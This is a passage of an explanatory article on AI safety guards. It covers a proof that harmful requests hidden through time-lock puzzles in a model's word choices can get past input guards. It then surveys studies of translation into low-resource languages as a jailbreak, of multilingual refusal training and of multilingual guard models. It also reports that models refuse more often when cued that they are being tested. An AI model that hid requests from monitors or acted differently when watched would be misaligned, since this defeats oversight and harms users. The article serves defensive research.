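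If the primes are 7 and 11, *n* is 77 and the divisor for the exponent is 60. With *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, a solver who doesn't know the primes squares ten times and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The puzzle's creator divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16 directly. Real puzzles use numbers hundreds of digits long and far more squarings. The sender encrypts the harmful request with a key derived from the solution.

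The sender hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the random choices a language model makes as it writes. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "sweet" and "ripe" each have a probability of one half, a single random bit decides between them. The sender replaces the random bits with the bits of the puzzle and the ciphertext, which also look random, so the resulting prompt is statistically like any innocent prompt from the same source.

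A recipient with the same text generator can recalculate the probabilities and read the bits back from the words. This is harder when the probabilities are uneven. For example, if a word has a probability of one quarter, two bits determine whether it appears, with 00 meaning yes and any other pair meaning no. If the word is absent, the recipient knows only that the bits were not 00. The procedure in the proof carries this uncertainty into the next choice, so later words resolve it and no information is lost.

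A guard could also read the bits back, but it would not have time to solve the puzzle. Without solving the puzzle, it could not detect whether there was one.

Ball and colleagues prove related results for models that cooperate with the sender. If the model and the sender share a secret key, or if the model has a public key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to it, the guard fails even when it has much more computing time. These results also need weaker cryptographic assumptions than time-lock puzzles do.

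Their result for output guards is stronger still in one respect, because it covers guards that have access to both prompt and answer and run for longer than the model does. But it assumes a measure of harm that no guard can access and that depends on a hidden message in the answer. Recovering that message would take exponentially longer than the model took to write it, so no ordinary reader could recover it either, and an answer that no reader can decode is not an evasion. The result fits better with harms that appear only when someone acts on an answer, such as their example of a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers.

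### From the theorems to working guards

The proof of the theorem on input guards fails if the guard can do everything the model can, so a natural response is to use a more capable guard. Ball and colleagues answer that an operator with such a guard could use it in place of the untrusted model, and would still have to make sure the guard was safe. Their objection is fair when a full-sized guard runs on every message, but Anthropic's final system avoids some of that computation by sending only about one exchange in 18 to its larger guard.

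The probe in that system also falls outside the theorem's second premise, because it reads the model's internal state. If a model had solved a puzzle and begun to work on the hidden request, its internal state might contain some trace of the request. The theorem does not rule this out, since its conclusion is only that guards without access to the model's internals are insufficient. But nobody has shown that a probe would find such a trace. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than their other guards did.

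A guard that blocks text it cannot read stops most encodings in current use, including ciphers it has not encountered before. It does not stop the hidden-puzzle construction, because that prompt is readable. But an ordinary model would not look for bits in a user's choice of words unless instructed to. If the instruction were in the prompt, an input guard could detect it and block it as an attempt to set up a code. The proof therefore needs a model with the decoding procedure already built in.

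Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived before someone exploited them. They cite a 2016 attack on the Ethereum blockchain that took more than $60 million through a flaw once regarded as a theoretical curiosity. The comparison is a good reason not to promise that a guard will catch everything. It is little help in estimating how often a guard on today's models will fail, because the theorem shows only that some model and some prompts would defeat the guard. To measure the miss rate, an operator still has to test the guard on the model it protects, with encodings that the model can read.

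## Translation and the refusals of language models

A model can answer a translated request without a decoding step if it reads the language. If a user asks in Swahili how to cut up a "nanasi" (pineapple), an English word list has no matching entry. Guards stronger than word lists also have gaps outside English. The LLM judges that Li and colleagues tested missed some harmful requests in Chinese that they had flagged in English, and guard models trained on many languages cover some better than others. When the input guard misses a request, the next defence is the model's own refusal.

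Developers use mainly English examples to teach models to refuse, so the refusals may not carry over to other languages. Researchers have tested this since 2023, usually by translating a set of harmful requests and counting the harmful answers.

### What a bypass rate mixes together

The share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer goes by several names, including bypass rate, jailbreak rate and attack success rate. A harmful answer requires that the model doesn't refuse, that it understands the request, and that it can write something useful in reply:

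P(harmful answer) = P(no refusal) × P(understands, given no refusal) × P(useful answer, given both)

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in English and gives useful answers to the rest, so its bypass rate is 10%. In another language it refuses only 50%, understands half of the others, and writes a useful answer to 40% of those. The bypass rate is again 10% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4), even though the model refuses far fewer requests. If the developer improved the model's command of that language without changing its refusals, the rate could rise to 50%.

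In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) measured models' willingness to help with harmful requests separately from their writing ability. They gave ten models a web-fetching tool and sent them 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a page that would help. The model first decided whether to fetch the page, which takes no skill in writing the user's language, and then wrote its answer. Translating the requests into six other languages raised the average share of pages fetched from 46.9% to 67.4%.

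In the four commercial models, the share for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, a Nigerian language. The share for harmless requests stayed near 95% in both languages, though it had little room to rise. The table shows two models in which changing the language had opposite effects on harm. The last column is approximate because it is the product of the other two.

| Model and request language | Fetched the page | Harmful answers after fetching | Harmful answers overall |
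|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, English | 64.2% | 40.0% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Swahili | 98.0% | 10.8% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, English | 21.3% | 44.4% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Igbo | 77.4% | 79.9% | 62% |

Llama 3.2 3B almost never declined to fetch a page for a Swahili request, but it produced fewer harmful answers than in English. A test that counted only harmful answers would therefore make the model look safer in Swahili. Claude Haiku 4.5 could use what it fetched, and its overall rate rose more than sixfold.

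A model has to understand a request to see that it is harmful, so even the decision to fetch does not measure refusal alone. Nawal and colleagues therefore also audited the harmless answers of four small models that had to write in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0% of these were real refusals. In 51.5%, the model wrote that it had difficulty with the language or wrote something that did not do the task. Chinese and Hindi have plenty of text online, so this problem is not limited to languages with little of it.

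Language models probably refuse less reliably in rare languages. *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found no consistent rise in harmful answers when prompts changed from English to these languages. Refusals became less common, but the share of answers that neither refused nor helped rose sharply. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found something similar in Yoruba, where most of the apparent safety came from models failing to engage with the request.

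Harmfulness scores have the same weakness. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that when Llama 3.1 8B complied with long role-play prompts, its answers averaged 73 out of 100 for harmfulness in English and 51 in other languages. The model seems to have followed the role-play less competently in the other languages. The test also capped answers at 768 tokens, which cut off more answers in scripts that need more tokens for the same text.

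The choice of scorer can change the result entirely. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sent 50 requests in low-resource languages (those with little text available for training) to three models, giving 150 answers. A scorer that looks for refusal phrases counted 144 successes, a fine-tuned scoring model counted 94, and a stricter scorer counted 4. Translation ranked first among eight attacks under the first two scorers and last under the third. Part of the reason is that 31 of the 50 answers from the model Vicuna only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

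### From GPT-4 to 79 languages

The best-known result comes from *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023). As Sabadin and colleagues recount, harmful requests got past GPT-4's safeguards less than 1% of the time in English and 79% of the time in low-resource languages. The rate for high-resource languages was below 15%, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field.

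The 79% is the rate for a combined attack, which succeeds if any one of a group of languages works. If each of three languages worked on 40% of requests, independently of the others, at least one would work on 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78% of them. The combined rate is a fair estimate of how often a determined sender who can try several languages would succeed, but an ordinary speaker of one language would see a lower rate.

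Also in 2023, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, by Deng, Zhang and colleagues, reported that the average rate of unsafe answers rose from about 11% to 55% as the language's resources decreased. The paper introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 English prompts translated into nine languages, and several later studies use this set. *The Language Barrier*, by Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), measured harmfulness separately from the ability to follow instructions. GPT-4 gave a relevant response to only about 80% of prompts in low-resource languages, compared with nearly all in high-resource ones.

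None of these rates shows how much of the harm is due to translation, since a model may answer some of the requests in English too. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, dealt with this by counting only requests that a model had answered safely in English. For a language *L*, the conditional bypass rate is

*B*(*L*) = (requests safe in English and unsafe in *L*) / (requests safe in English).

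Here is how it would work for two invented models, each given the same 100 harmful requests.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 90 | 50 |
| Of those, unsafe in translation | 27 | 14 |
| Unsafe in English | 10 | 50 |
| Of those, still unsafe in translation | 8 | 40 |
| All unsafe answers in translation | 35 | 54 |
| Conditional bypass rate | 27/90 = 30% | 14/50 = 28% |

Translation raises model A's unsafe answers by 25 and model B's by only 4, mostly because B already answered half the requests unsafely in English. The conditional rate corrects for this difference, and by that measure the two models are about equally easy to bypass.

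But the two rates are based on different requests. The 50 that B answered safely in English are probably the most blatant, which are the easiest for any model to refuse. If A also answered all 50 safely in English but answered 10 of them unsafely after translation, its rate on these shared requests would be 10/50 = 20%. This is well below B's 28%, although A did slightly worse than B on its own 90 requests. The ranking changes only because different requests are counted.

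Migone tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages and found average conditional bypass rates ranging from 21.9% to 44.4%. Nine of the ten models changed rank when Migone calculated the rates under three different schemes for choosing the English baseline. The evidence that translation gets past many English refusals is therefore much stronger than any ranking of models based on it.

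The highest bypass rates were concentrated in certain language families, which were broadly the same for every model. This pattern is harder to interpret because it overlaps with degenerate translations, which are so garbled that they may no longer carry the request. If machine translation is worst for a particular family, a high bypass rate there could come from the languages or from the translations. The differences between models in this pattern remained after all of Migone's controls, so bad translation cannot fully explain the pattern.

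Welo Data (2026) lists Migone as its vice-president of research and innovation. The company sells multilingual safety evaluations, so it has an interest in finding a gap. Its article *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes what appears to be the same experiment, which used commercial machine translation, human spot checks and an automated grader for more than 210,000 outputs. Every model received identical translations, so comparisons between models are more reliable than comparisons between languages.

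Any conditional rate also partly reflects chance. If a model answers a borderline request unsafely half the time in every language, then half of its safe English answers will be followed by an unsafe answer to the translated request, even though the language made no difference. Repeating each request several times in English would show how much of the rate is due to chance.

### Models that fail more often in English

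In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues ran each MultiJail prompt ten times in each of ten languages on 61 configurations of commercial models, producing 1.9 million responses. In 22 of the configurations, the failure rate was highest in English, which complicates the usual account that guardrails are weaker in other languages.

They analysed the responses with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. Here the students are models and a correct answer is a safe one. The probability that model *j* responds safely to prompt *i* in language *L* is

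P(safe) = σ( α*ᵢ* [ (θ*ⱼ* + δ*ⱼL*) − (β*ᵢ* + γ*L* + τ*ᵢL*) ] ),

where σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The terms are:

- θ, the model's general safety, and δ, its adjustment for the language;
- β, how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English;
- γ, the extra difficulty of the language across all prompts;
- τ, the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language;
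- α, how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. If α = 1, θ = 2 and β = 0, the model responds safely with probability σ(2) ≈ 88%. For a prompt with τ = 0.7 in a language with γ = 0.3, this drops to σ(1) ≈ 73%, unless the model has a positive δ that offsets the difference.

The count of 22 makes the reversal look more widespread than it is. It consists of all 16 Grok configurations, all 4 DeepSeek configurations and 2 of the 5 Claude configurations. The team tested each model at up to four settings for output randomness, so the 16 Grok configurations probably represent only four models. DeepSeek's overall failure rate was only about 3%, which leaves little room for differences between languages. Grok's gap was considerable, with 22.0% of responses unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

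Poor comprehension does not seem to explain Grok's result. An automated check classified only 2.2% of its responses as failures to understand, and correcting for them changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point. The team also read 300 pairs of prompts and responses and found detailed compliance in English alongside short refusals in low-resource languages. A second prompt set, XSafety, again produced 22 reversed configurations, this time out of 53, but eight fewer came from Grok and eight more from GPT. Some reversals are evidently real, but which models show them depends partly on the prompts.

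Migone's measure could not have detected a reversal, because it counts changes from safe to unsafe and ignores changes the other way. If a model with Grok's rates answers 100 requests, 22 answers are unsafe in English and 12 in Bengali. Perhaps 15 of the 22 become safe in Bengali and 5 of the other 78 become unsafe. The conditional bypass rate is then 5/78, or about 6%, even though the model is safer in Bengali overall. Those 5 requests matter to a sender who wants a harmful answer, because they got safe answers in English. An operator who wants to know which users the model protects least needs the total number of unsafe answers in each language. Migone's rates of 21.9% to 44.4% are too high for this difference in counting to explain, but they come from other prompts and a much longer list of languages.

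Open models also differ in whether they refuse more or less often outside English. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) measured refusals of harmful prompts in Indian languages, with cues that suggested either real use or a test. When the cue suggested real use, Gemma 3 27B refused 71.9% of prompts in English and 93.0% in Kannada, while Qwen2.5 72B refused 75.9% in English and 59.8% in Tamil.

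Telling the models they were being evaluated raised refusals in all 24 combinations of model and language. For Qwen3 32B, it also narrowed the gap between English and Kannada from 17.1 points to 2.6. If models recognise a safety benchmark as a test, the benchmark may therefore understate how much protection they lose in other languages.

A small test from September 2026 fits the older pattern. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, in English and five other languages. Gaikwad left out the 25 copyright requests because the model could recite English song lyrics but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so a harmless answer in Yoruba showed a lack of skill. The remaining 75 requests drew no unsafe answers in English and 35 across the other five languages, or 9.3% of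 375 answers.

Gaikwad reports a probability of 0.0013 that a difference this large would arise by chance. This figure is somewhat too low, because the calculation treats the 375 answers as independent although they come from the same 75 requests. The result does not depend on pooling the languages, though. In Swahili alone, 8 of 75 answers were unsafe, and the same one-sided test gives a probability of about 0.003 for 8 against 0.

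The labels are a bigger worry because a guard model with only about a billion parameters classified the answers as safe or unsafe, and no Yoruba speaker checked them. Gaikwad considers the fall from 79% in 2023 to 9.3% consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. That may be partly right, but the two numbers come from different models and requests, and the earlier one combined several languages.

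Recent open models still show larger gaps. According to *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), Olmo, Gemma and two Apertus models gave unsafe answers to translated requests 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as to the English originals.

### What a bad translation does to the rate

Two studies from May 2026 appear to disagree on how much translation quality matters. Zhang and colleagues found that it explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, the extra difficulty of a prompt in a particular language. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found strong correlations between translation quality and successful bypasses in African languages.

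Better translations produced more bypasses in the African-language study but were associated with slightly safer responses in Zhang and colleagues' data. Both effects are plausible. A bad translation can garble a request until the model cannot help, which lowers the bypass rate, or it can remove the part that would have prompted a refusal. MultiJail's translators turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car" and "roofie a drink" into "steal a drink" in at least one language each. Explaining how to warm up a car is not a bypass, but a scorer may compare the answer with the wrong request.

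The difference in strength probably comes partly from how much translation quality varied. Native speakers rated 945 of MultiJail's translated prompts and found notable problems or worse in about 11%. When nearly all the translations are adequate, quality can't explain much of the overall variation, even if a few very bad ones distort individual results. The team found six severe mistranslations among the prompts with the most extreme τ. The African-language study relied on automated prompts whose quality varied between languages, so quality could explain more of the variation there.

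Results also depend on who writes the prompt. When native speakers conducted the conversations in the African-language study, the attack success rate in isiZulu ranged from 29% to 79% depending on the person. In English it ranged from 79% to 94%, so those models were not safe in English either. Persistent questioning over several turns accounted for much of the effect that other studies attribute to translation.

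A correct translation can still sound foreign. Native speakers judged that 12 of 30 perfectly translated MultiJail prompts with extreme values of τ had a cultural mismatch, such as a reference to the FBI or an American slur. Rewriting prompts to fit the local culture exposed more failures than direct translation did in *TukaBench*, but in *How I Aligned Your Model* it lowered the rate of unsafe answers to HarmBench requests for five of seven leading models. A direct translation may therefore overstate or understate the risk from a native speaker.

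The gap persists under stricter checks on translation. Nawal and colleagues found that models fetched harmful pages 27.5 points more often for Igbo requests than for English ones. The gap was still 23.3 points when they kept only translations that independent judges had confirmed as preserving the meaning and harmful intent.

### A refusal direction learned in English

One proposed cause is how models represent harm internally. At each layer, a model represents text as a list of thousands of numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. Subtracting the average point for harmless English prompts from the average for harmful ones gives an arrow from harmless to harmful. This arrow is called the refusal direction because earlier research found that models' refusals depend largely on it. If a harmful Swahili prompt does not move the model's internal state in this direction, the model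 may interpret the prompt correctly without refusing it.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, tested this with LoDNA, a dataset of harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of English prompts, and then wrote a second version of each to suit the local culture. The team calculated the English arrow *r*(en) and the corresponding arrow *r*(*L*) for each language, subtracting harmless prompts in that same language so that the language itself would cancel out. They then measured how much of the English arrow the other one contained:

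retained component = ( *r*(en) · *r*(*L*) ) / ( *r*(en) · *r*(en) ) × 100%.

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. In two dimensions, if the English arrow is (4, 0) and the other is (1, 3), the top of the fraction is 4 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 4 and the bottom is 16, so the retained component is 25%. The second arrow is nearly as long as the first but points mostly in a different direction. A negative value means harmful prompts move the model's state slightly towards the harmless side of the English arrow.

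The table gives the values for literal translations at layer 16 of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Eleven of the twelve values are below 10%. The exception is Swahili in Llama, where the ratio of the dot products is 4.7303 / 17.3232 = 27.3%. Swahili's value is negative in the other two models, so the language can't be inherently closer to English in this respect. The reason is more likely something about how the developer trained Llama. The culturally adapted prompts gave almost the same result, 27.7%, so the exception does not depend on literal wording.

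Oppong and colleagues chose not to use the models' answers, so their evidence is about geometry rather than behaviour. A model could still refuse Hausa requests through some other direction. Intervening in a model is a stronger test. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) removed the English arrow from Qwen2.5 14B's internal states, or added it, while the model processed prompts in other languages.

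In Belarusian, removing the English direction raised the share of harmful requests that the model complied with from 24% to 99%, and adding it cut compliance to 1%. The model's refusals in Belarusian clearly depend on this direction. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model complied with 88% and 92% of requests before any change, so there were few refusals to remove. Adding the direction had a limited effect in languages that the model represents very differently from English. The direction thus seems to work in some languages and not others, and it may work in Belarusian because the model knows Russian, a closely related language.

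A low retained component could mean that the model fails to recognise harm, or that it recognises harm but does not act on it. Oppong and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, as does *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026). If they are right, a developer could improve refusals by connecting them to the model's existing understanding of harm, without collecting harmful examples in every language.

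### Training refusals on meaning

Shen and colleagues translated training data to teach the model to refuse in the weaker languages. Training in high-resource languages reduced harmful answers, but training in low-resource languages made little or no difference.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, instead attached safety training to the layer where language matters least. They gave a model the same questions in several languages and grouped its internal states in two ways, by question and by language. For each grouping they calculated a silhouette score, which is high when points lie close to their own group and far from the others. In the early and late layers, the states clustered by language. Around the middle they clustered by question, so an English question lay close to its Swahili and Bengali translations and apart from English questions about other things. The team chose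 the layer with the largest difference,

*L*\* = argmax over layers ( *S*(question) − *S*(language) ),

and called it the semantic bottleneck. The training then has two more steps. A small network, with less than 0.2% as many parameters as the model, learns to classify requests as harmless or harmful from the state at that layer. The model itself then learns to write its answers with the network's score as an extra input, so that it associates a high score with refusing. All the safety training used English, Chinese and Korean.

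LASA cut Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful answers from 24.7% to 2.8%, averaged over two benchmarks and ten languages. Much of that improvement was possible without LASA. The table gives the rates on MultiJail, including those for two standard preference-training methods, KTO and ORPO. KTO is the closest comparison because LASA's last step is a modified form of it.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, ten languages | Llama 3.1 8B, Swahili | Qwen2.5 7B, ten languages | Qwen2.5 7B, Swahili |
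|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 21.0% | 46% | 12.5% | 56% |
| KTO | 3.4% | 19% | 7.8% | 57% |
| ORPO | 5.1% | 28% | 6.4% | 45% |
| LASA | 1.7% | 8% | 2.5% | 13% |

For Llama, KTO alone achieved most of the reduction. LASA's advantage is clearest for Swahili in Qwen2.5, where KTO had no effect. On translated HarmBench requests, LASA cut that model's rate of harmful answers in Swahili from 86% to 25%. For Llama in Bengali, however, LASA's HarmBench rate of 17% was slightly worse than the 15% for KTO and ORPO.

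LASA's success in Swahili is also evidence about the cause. Oppong and colleagues found almost no trace of the English refusal direction when they gave Swahili prompts to a Qwen2.5 model. Yet a classifier trained only on English, Chinese and Korean examples greatly improved Swahili refusals by using information from Qwen2.5's middle layer. That layer apparently contained information about harm in a form that the difference between two averages did not capture.

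The rates before training also depend heavily on how they are measured. Yang and colleagues found that the original Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 11% of HarmBench requests in English and 58% in Swahili, while Gaikwad found rates of 0% and 10.7% for the same model. Both studies found a gap between the languages, but their Swahili rates differ more than fivefold. They sampled different requests from HarmBench and used different graders, GPT-4o in one study and the small guard model in the other.

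A model that refuses everything would score zero on all these tests. LASA did not damage general ability. Llama's average score on tests of knowledge, conversation and arithmetic rose slightly, from 53.2 to 53.8 in English and from 40.2 to 41.1 in other languages. But the ability tests contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they would not show whether the model had become too quick to refuse such requests.

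LASA's method also depends on the model's ability in the language. Across the sizes of Qwen2.5, the small network's accuracy on Swahili rose with the model's general Swahili test scores and then levelled off. The smallest models gain least from the method, although they are also the least able to produce a useful harmful answer. An operator who rents a model over the internet cannot retrain it this way and needs a separate guard that works in the user's language.

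## Guards for many languages, mixed languages and romanised writing

A separate guard for the user's language could be another word list, but it would need more than one translation of "pineapple". Finnish nouns change with their role in the sentence, and "of the pineapple" is "ananaksen", which does not contain the dictionary form "ananas". Hindi speakers type the word in Devanagari or in Latin letters, and in Latin letters they spell it several ways. With 50 languages, ten forms of each word and four spellings of each form, the lists would need 2,000 entries for "pineapple" alone.

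A model pretrained on many languages can replace these lists with a single rule. Such a model turns each text *x* into a point *h*(*x*), and texts with the same meaning tend to land close together whatever their language, as they did in the middle layers that LASA uses. In the simplest case, the guard computes

*s*(*x*) = *w* · *h*(*x*) + *b*

and flags the text if *s*(*x*) is above zero. Training on labelled examples sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. If translating a text moves its point by a distance ε, the score changes by at most ‖*w*‖ε, where ‖*w*‖ is the length of *w*. Suppose ‖*w*‖ is 2 and ε is 0.3, so the score can change by up to 0.6. A request that scores 1.0 in English stays above zero in translation, but one that scores 0.5 might not. The shift tends to be larger for languages with little pretraining text, so a guard trained mainly on English is most likely to fail there.

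### Translating the training data

One way to build a multilingual guard is to translate English safety data and train the guard on the translations. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) did this in *PolyGuard* for 17 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Polish and Thai. They translated the English training data of the guard model WildGuard, which gave them 1.47 million examples, and added 430,000 real conversations between people and chatbots.

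Each translation inherited the label of its English original. To check this, bilingual raters judged 50 items in each language. They scored the translations 81 out of 100 on average. Translation seldom changed the label, since the majority verdict on a translation nearly always matched the majority verdict on the original (0.94, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But many of the labels were debatable in any language, since the raters' agreement with each other on whether an item was harmful was only 0.46 on the same scale.

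The team fine-tuned three general-purpose models on this data. The version built on Qwen2.5 7B scored an F1 of 87.1 on harmful prompts in the team's 17-language test, compared with 68.0 for Llama Guard 3. That test comes from the same English collection as the training data, which favours PolyGuard. On MultiJail, its F1 was 93.9 in English and 86.4 in the other languages. On XSafety, its F1 was 72.1 in English and 35.3 in the other languages, but most other guards' scores also fell by at least half, so problems with the test's labels or translations may explain part of the drop.

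PolyGuard did worst on Thai tweets, catching 46.5% of the toxic ones, although Thai is one of the 17 languages it covers. It caught 65.2% of toxic texts in Ukrainian, which is not one of those languages.

Part of the reason may be that translated prompts differ from what people post. Kumar and colleagues also trained versions on translations alone and on real conversations alone. On eight outside datasets, including the Thai tweets, the Qwen version caught 82.3% of unsafe texts after training on conversations and 79.8% after training on translations, even though there were less than a third as many conversations as translations. The gap was wider for the version built on Ministral 8B (85.8% and 77.1%), though the smallest model did slightly better with translations. Translated training data evidently helps most on translated tests. On the team's own translated test, the Qwen version scored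 85.0 after training on translations and 64.7 after training on conversations.

PolyGuard does not cover low-resource languages because its developers lacked good enough models for them. *PL-Guard* (2025), which presents a safety benchmark for Polish, describes significant gaps even for medium-resource languages such as Polish.

### Broad coverage from the base model

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, describes guard models that support 119 languages and dialects. That number comes from Qwen3, the general-purpose models on which the team built the guards. The safety training was much narrower. Of its 1.19 million examples, 49% were in Chinese or English, 47% were in 11 other languages, and less than 5%, or about 55,000, were in all remaining languages. The team used machine translation to add 15 languages, so most of the 119 probably had little or no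 safety data.

Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for texts on which reasonable policies differ. An operator can treat these texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The table gives F1 scores on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts, in 40 languages.

| Guard | English | Indonesian | 30 less common languages, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 92.1 | 75.3 | 83.9 |
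| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 74.8 | 54.9 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict | 90.2 | 68.2 | 72.2 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.2 | 74.6 | 78.6 |

The 8B guard does well in the 30 languages considering how little safety data they had, which supports the idea of a shared representation. Going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters added 12 points in the less common languages but only 2 in English. Switching to loose mode to reduce false alarms lowers the score by 40 points in those languages and 17 in English.

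Indonesian has the lowest score of the ten languages scored separately, although it had the fourth-largest share of the training data. PolyGuard scored almost the same on Indonesian, which is not among its 17 languages, so the Indonesian test items may be harder or have less consistent labels.

### From 13 training languages to 100

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, chose their training languages so that each would stand in for its neighbours. Both work for Repello AI, an AI security company. They started from XLM-R, a model pretrained on 100 languages, and proceeded as follows:

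1. Translate the MultiJail prompts into all 100 languages.
2. Run them through XLM-R and average the points for each language, so that every language has one point.
3. Sort the languages into eight clusters of nearby points.
4. Pick one or two well-resourced languages from each cluster, 13 in all including English, and translate 30,000 labelled English examples into the other 12.
5. Train XLM-R on the combined data to label texts safe or unsafe.

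The larger of the two resulting guards has 560 million parameters. Its average F1 over six benchmarks was 86.3 in English. In 11 low-resource languages absent from the safety training, its average ranged from 82.6 (Icelandic) to 86.3 (Javanese). The smaller guard scored 83.7 in English, and its weakest languages were Thai (77.7), Icelandic (78.5) and Hausa (79.1).

These averages overstate how well the guards work, because some of the benchmarks, such as HarmBench, contain only harmful requests. A guard that flagged every message would get a perfect F1 on them. JBB-Behaviors is more informative because it has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics. Flagging all of them gives 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 66.7. The smaller guard scored 62.4 in Thai, 66.4 in Hausa and 67.0 in Pashto, so in those languages it did little or no better than a guard that flags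 every message. The larger guard scored between 68.6 and 77.9 in the 11 languages, while Llama Guard 3 scored 88.3 in English.

Transfer works well on these tests. A version trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese, compared with 84.7 for a version trained on Assamese. In Sindhi, the Hindi version was slightly ahead, at 86.1 to 85.6. The clusters seem to matter less than the shared representation. On Indian languages, training on Hindi beat training on Chinese by 3.6 points, but on East and South-East Asian languages, Chinese beat Hindi by only 0.8 points. Training on both languages beat training on either one alone in both regions.

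### Translating each message first

An operator can translate each message into English and use an English guard instead of training a guard in many languages. A Swahili request about a "nanasi" becomes one about a pineapple, so even the English word list works. But both the translation and the guard have to succeed. If the translator preserves the harmful content of 90% of harmful messages, and the guard catches 90% of those, the system catches 81% of all harmful messages.

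In *Translate, then Detect*, Bell and colleagues (2025) compared this design with direct classification. They combined several translation systems with publicly available toxicity classifiers, rather than training a new one, and tested them on human-written, human-labelled texts in 17 languages. They measured AUC, the probability that a system rates a randomly chosen toxic text above a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

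The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites this study for the conclusion that translating first works better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. The study's main result seems to support this, since translating first worked better in 13 of the 16 languages for which the team had a classifier trained on other data. The next table shows 11 of the 16, ordered by how many documents a large web collection contains in each language.

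| Language | Web documents | Best AUC, classified directly | Best AUC, translated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 428 million | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Turkish | 89 million | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Arabic | 58 million | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Ukrainian | 48 million | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Thai | 36 million | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Hindi | 21 million | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Hebrew | 14 million | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Tamil | 5 million | 0.42 | 0.44 |
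| Malayalam | 3 million | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Telugu | 3 million | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Kannada | 2 million | 0.42 | 0.45 |

Both designs did worse than guessing in the bottom six languages, so an operator could not use either one there. Four of translation's 13 wins are in this group (Tamil, Malayalam, Telugu and Kannada). The other nine are all in languages with about 36 million documents or more.

The five Indian languages come from a single dataset with more than 5,000 texts per language, so scores as low as 0.38 reflect a systematic error rather than chance. The labels may be reversed. If so, each score *s* should be 1 − *s*, and direct classification would do best in four of the five languages.

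Some results do favour translation. In Amharic, which has the least web text of all 17 languages, translating first reached 0.99, against 0.88 for a classifier trained on similar Amharic data. That score is surprisingly high for an 8-billion-parameter translator and needs replication. When Bell and colleagues used the same small model as an LLM judge, it was also more accurate on translated text in six of seven low-resource languages. CREST scored about 3 points higher on English versions of a set of Indian-language prompts than on the prompts themselves.

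Still, the review's conclusion goes further than its evidence. Bell and colleagues found that translating helps more when a language has more resources and the translator is better, so the case for it is weakest in low-resource languages. They also compared translation with small, mostly older classifiers rather than with guards such as Qwen3Guard. Translating first is a sensible default for Turkish or Ukrainian, but it is not yet clear whether the same is true for Kannada.

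General-purpose models can also refuse to translate toxic text, and the English classifier then receives the refusal instead of the message. Fine-tuning one model on translation lowered its refusal rate in all 17 languages and improved detection in 11 of them, mainly the better-resourced ones. An operator could also escalate any message that the translator refuses.

### Keeping language itself out of the verdict

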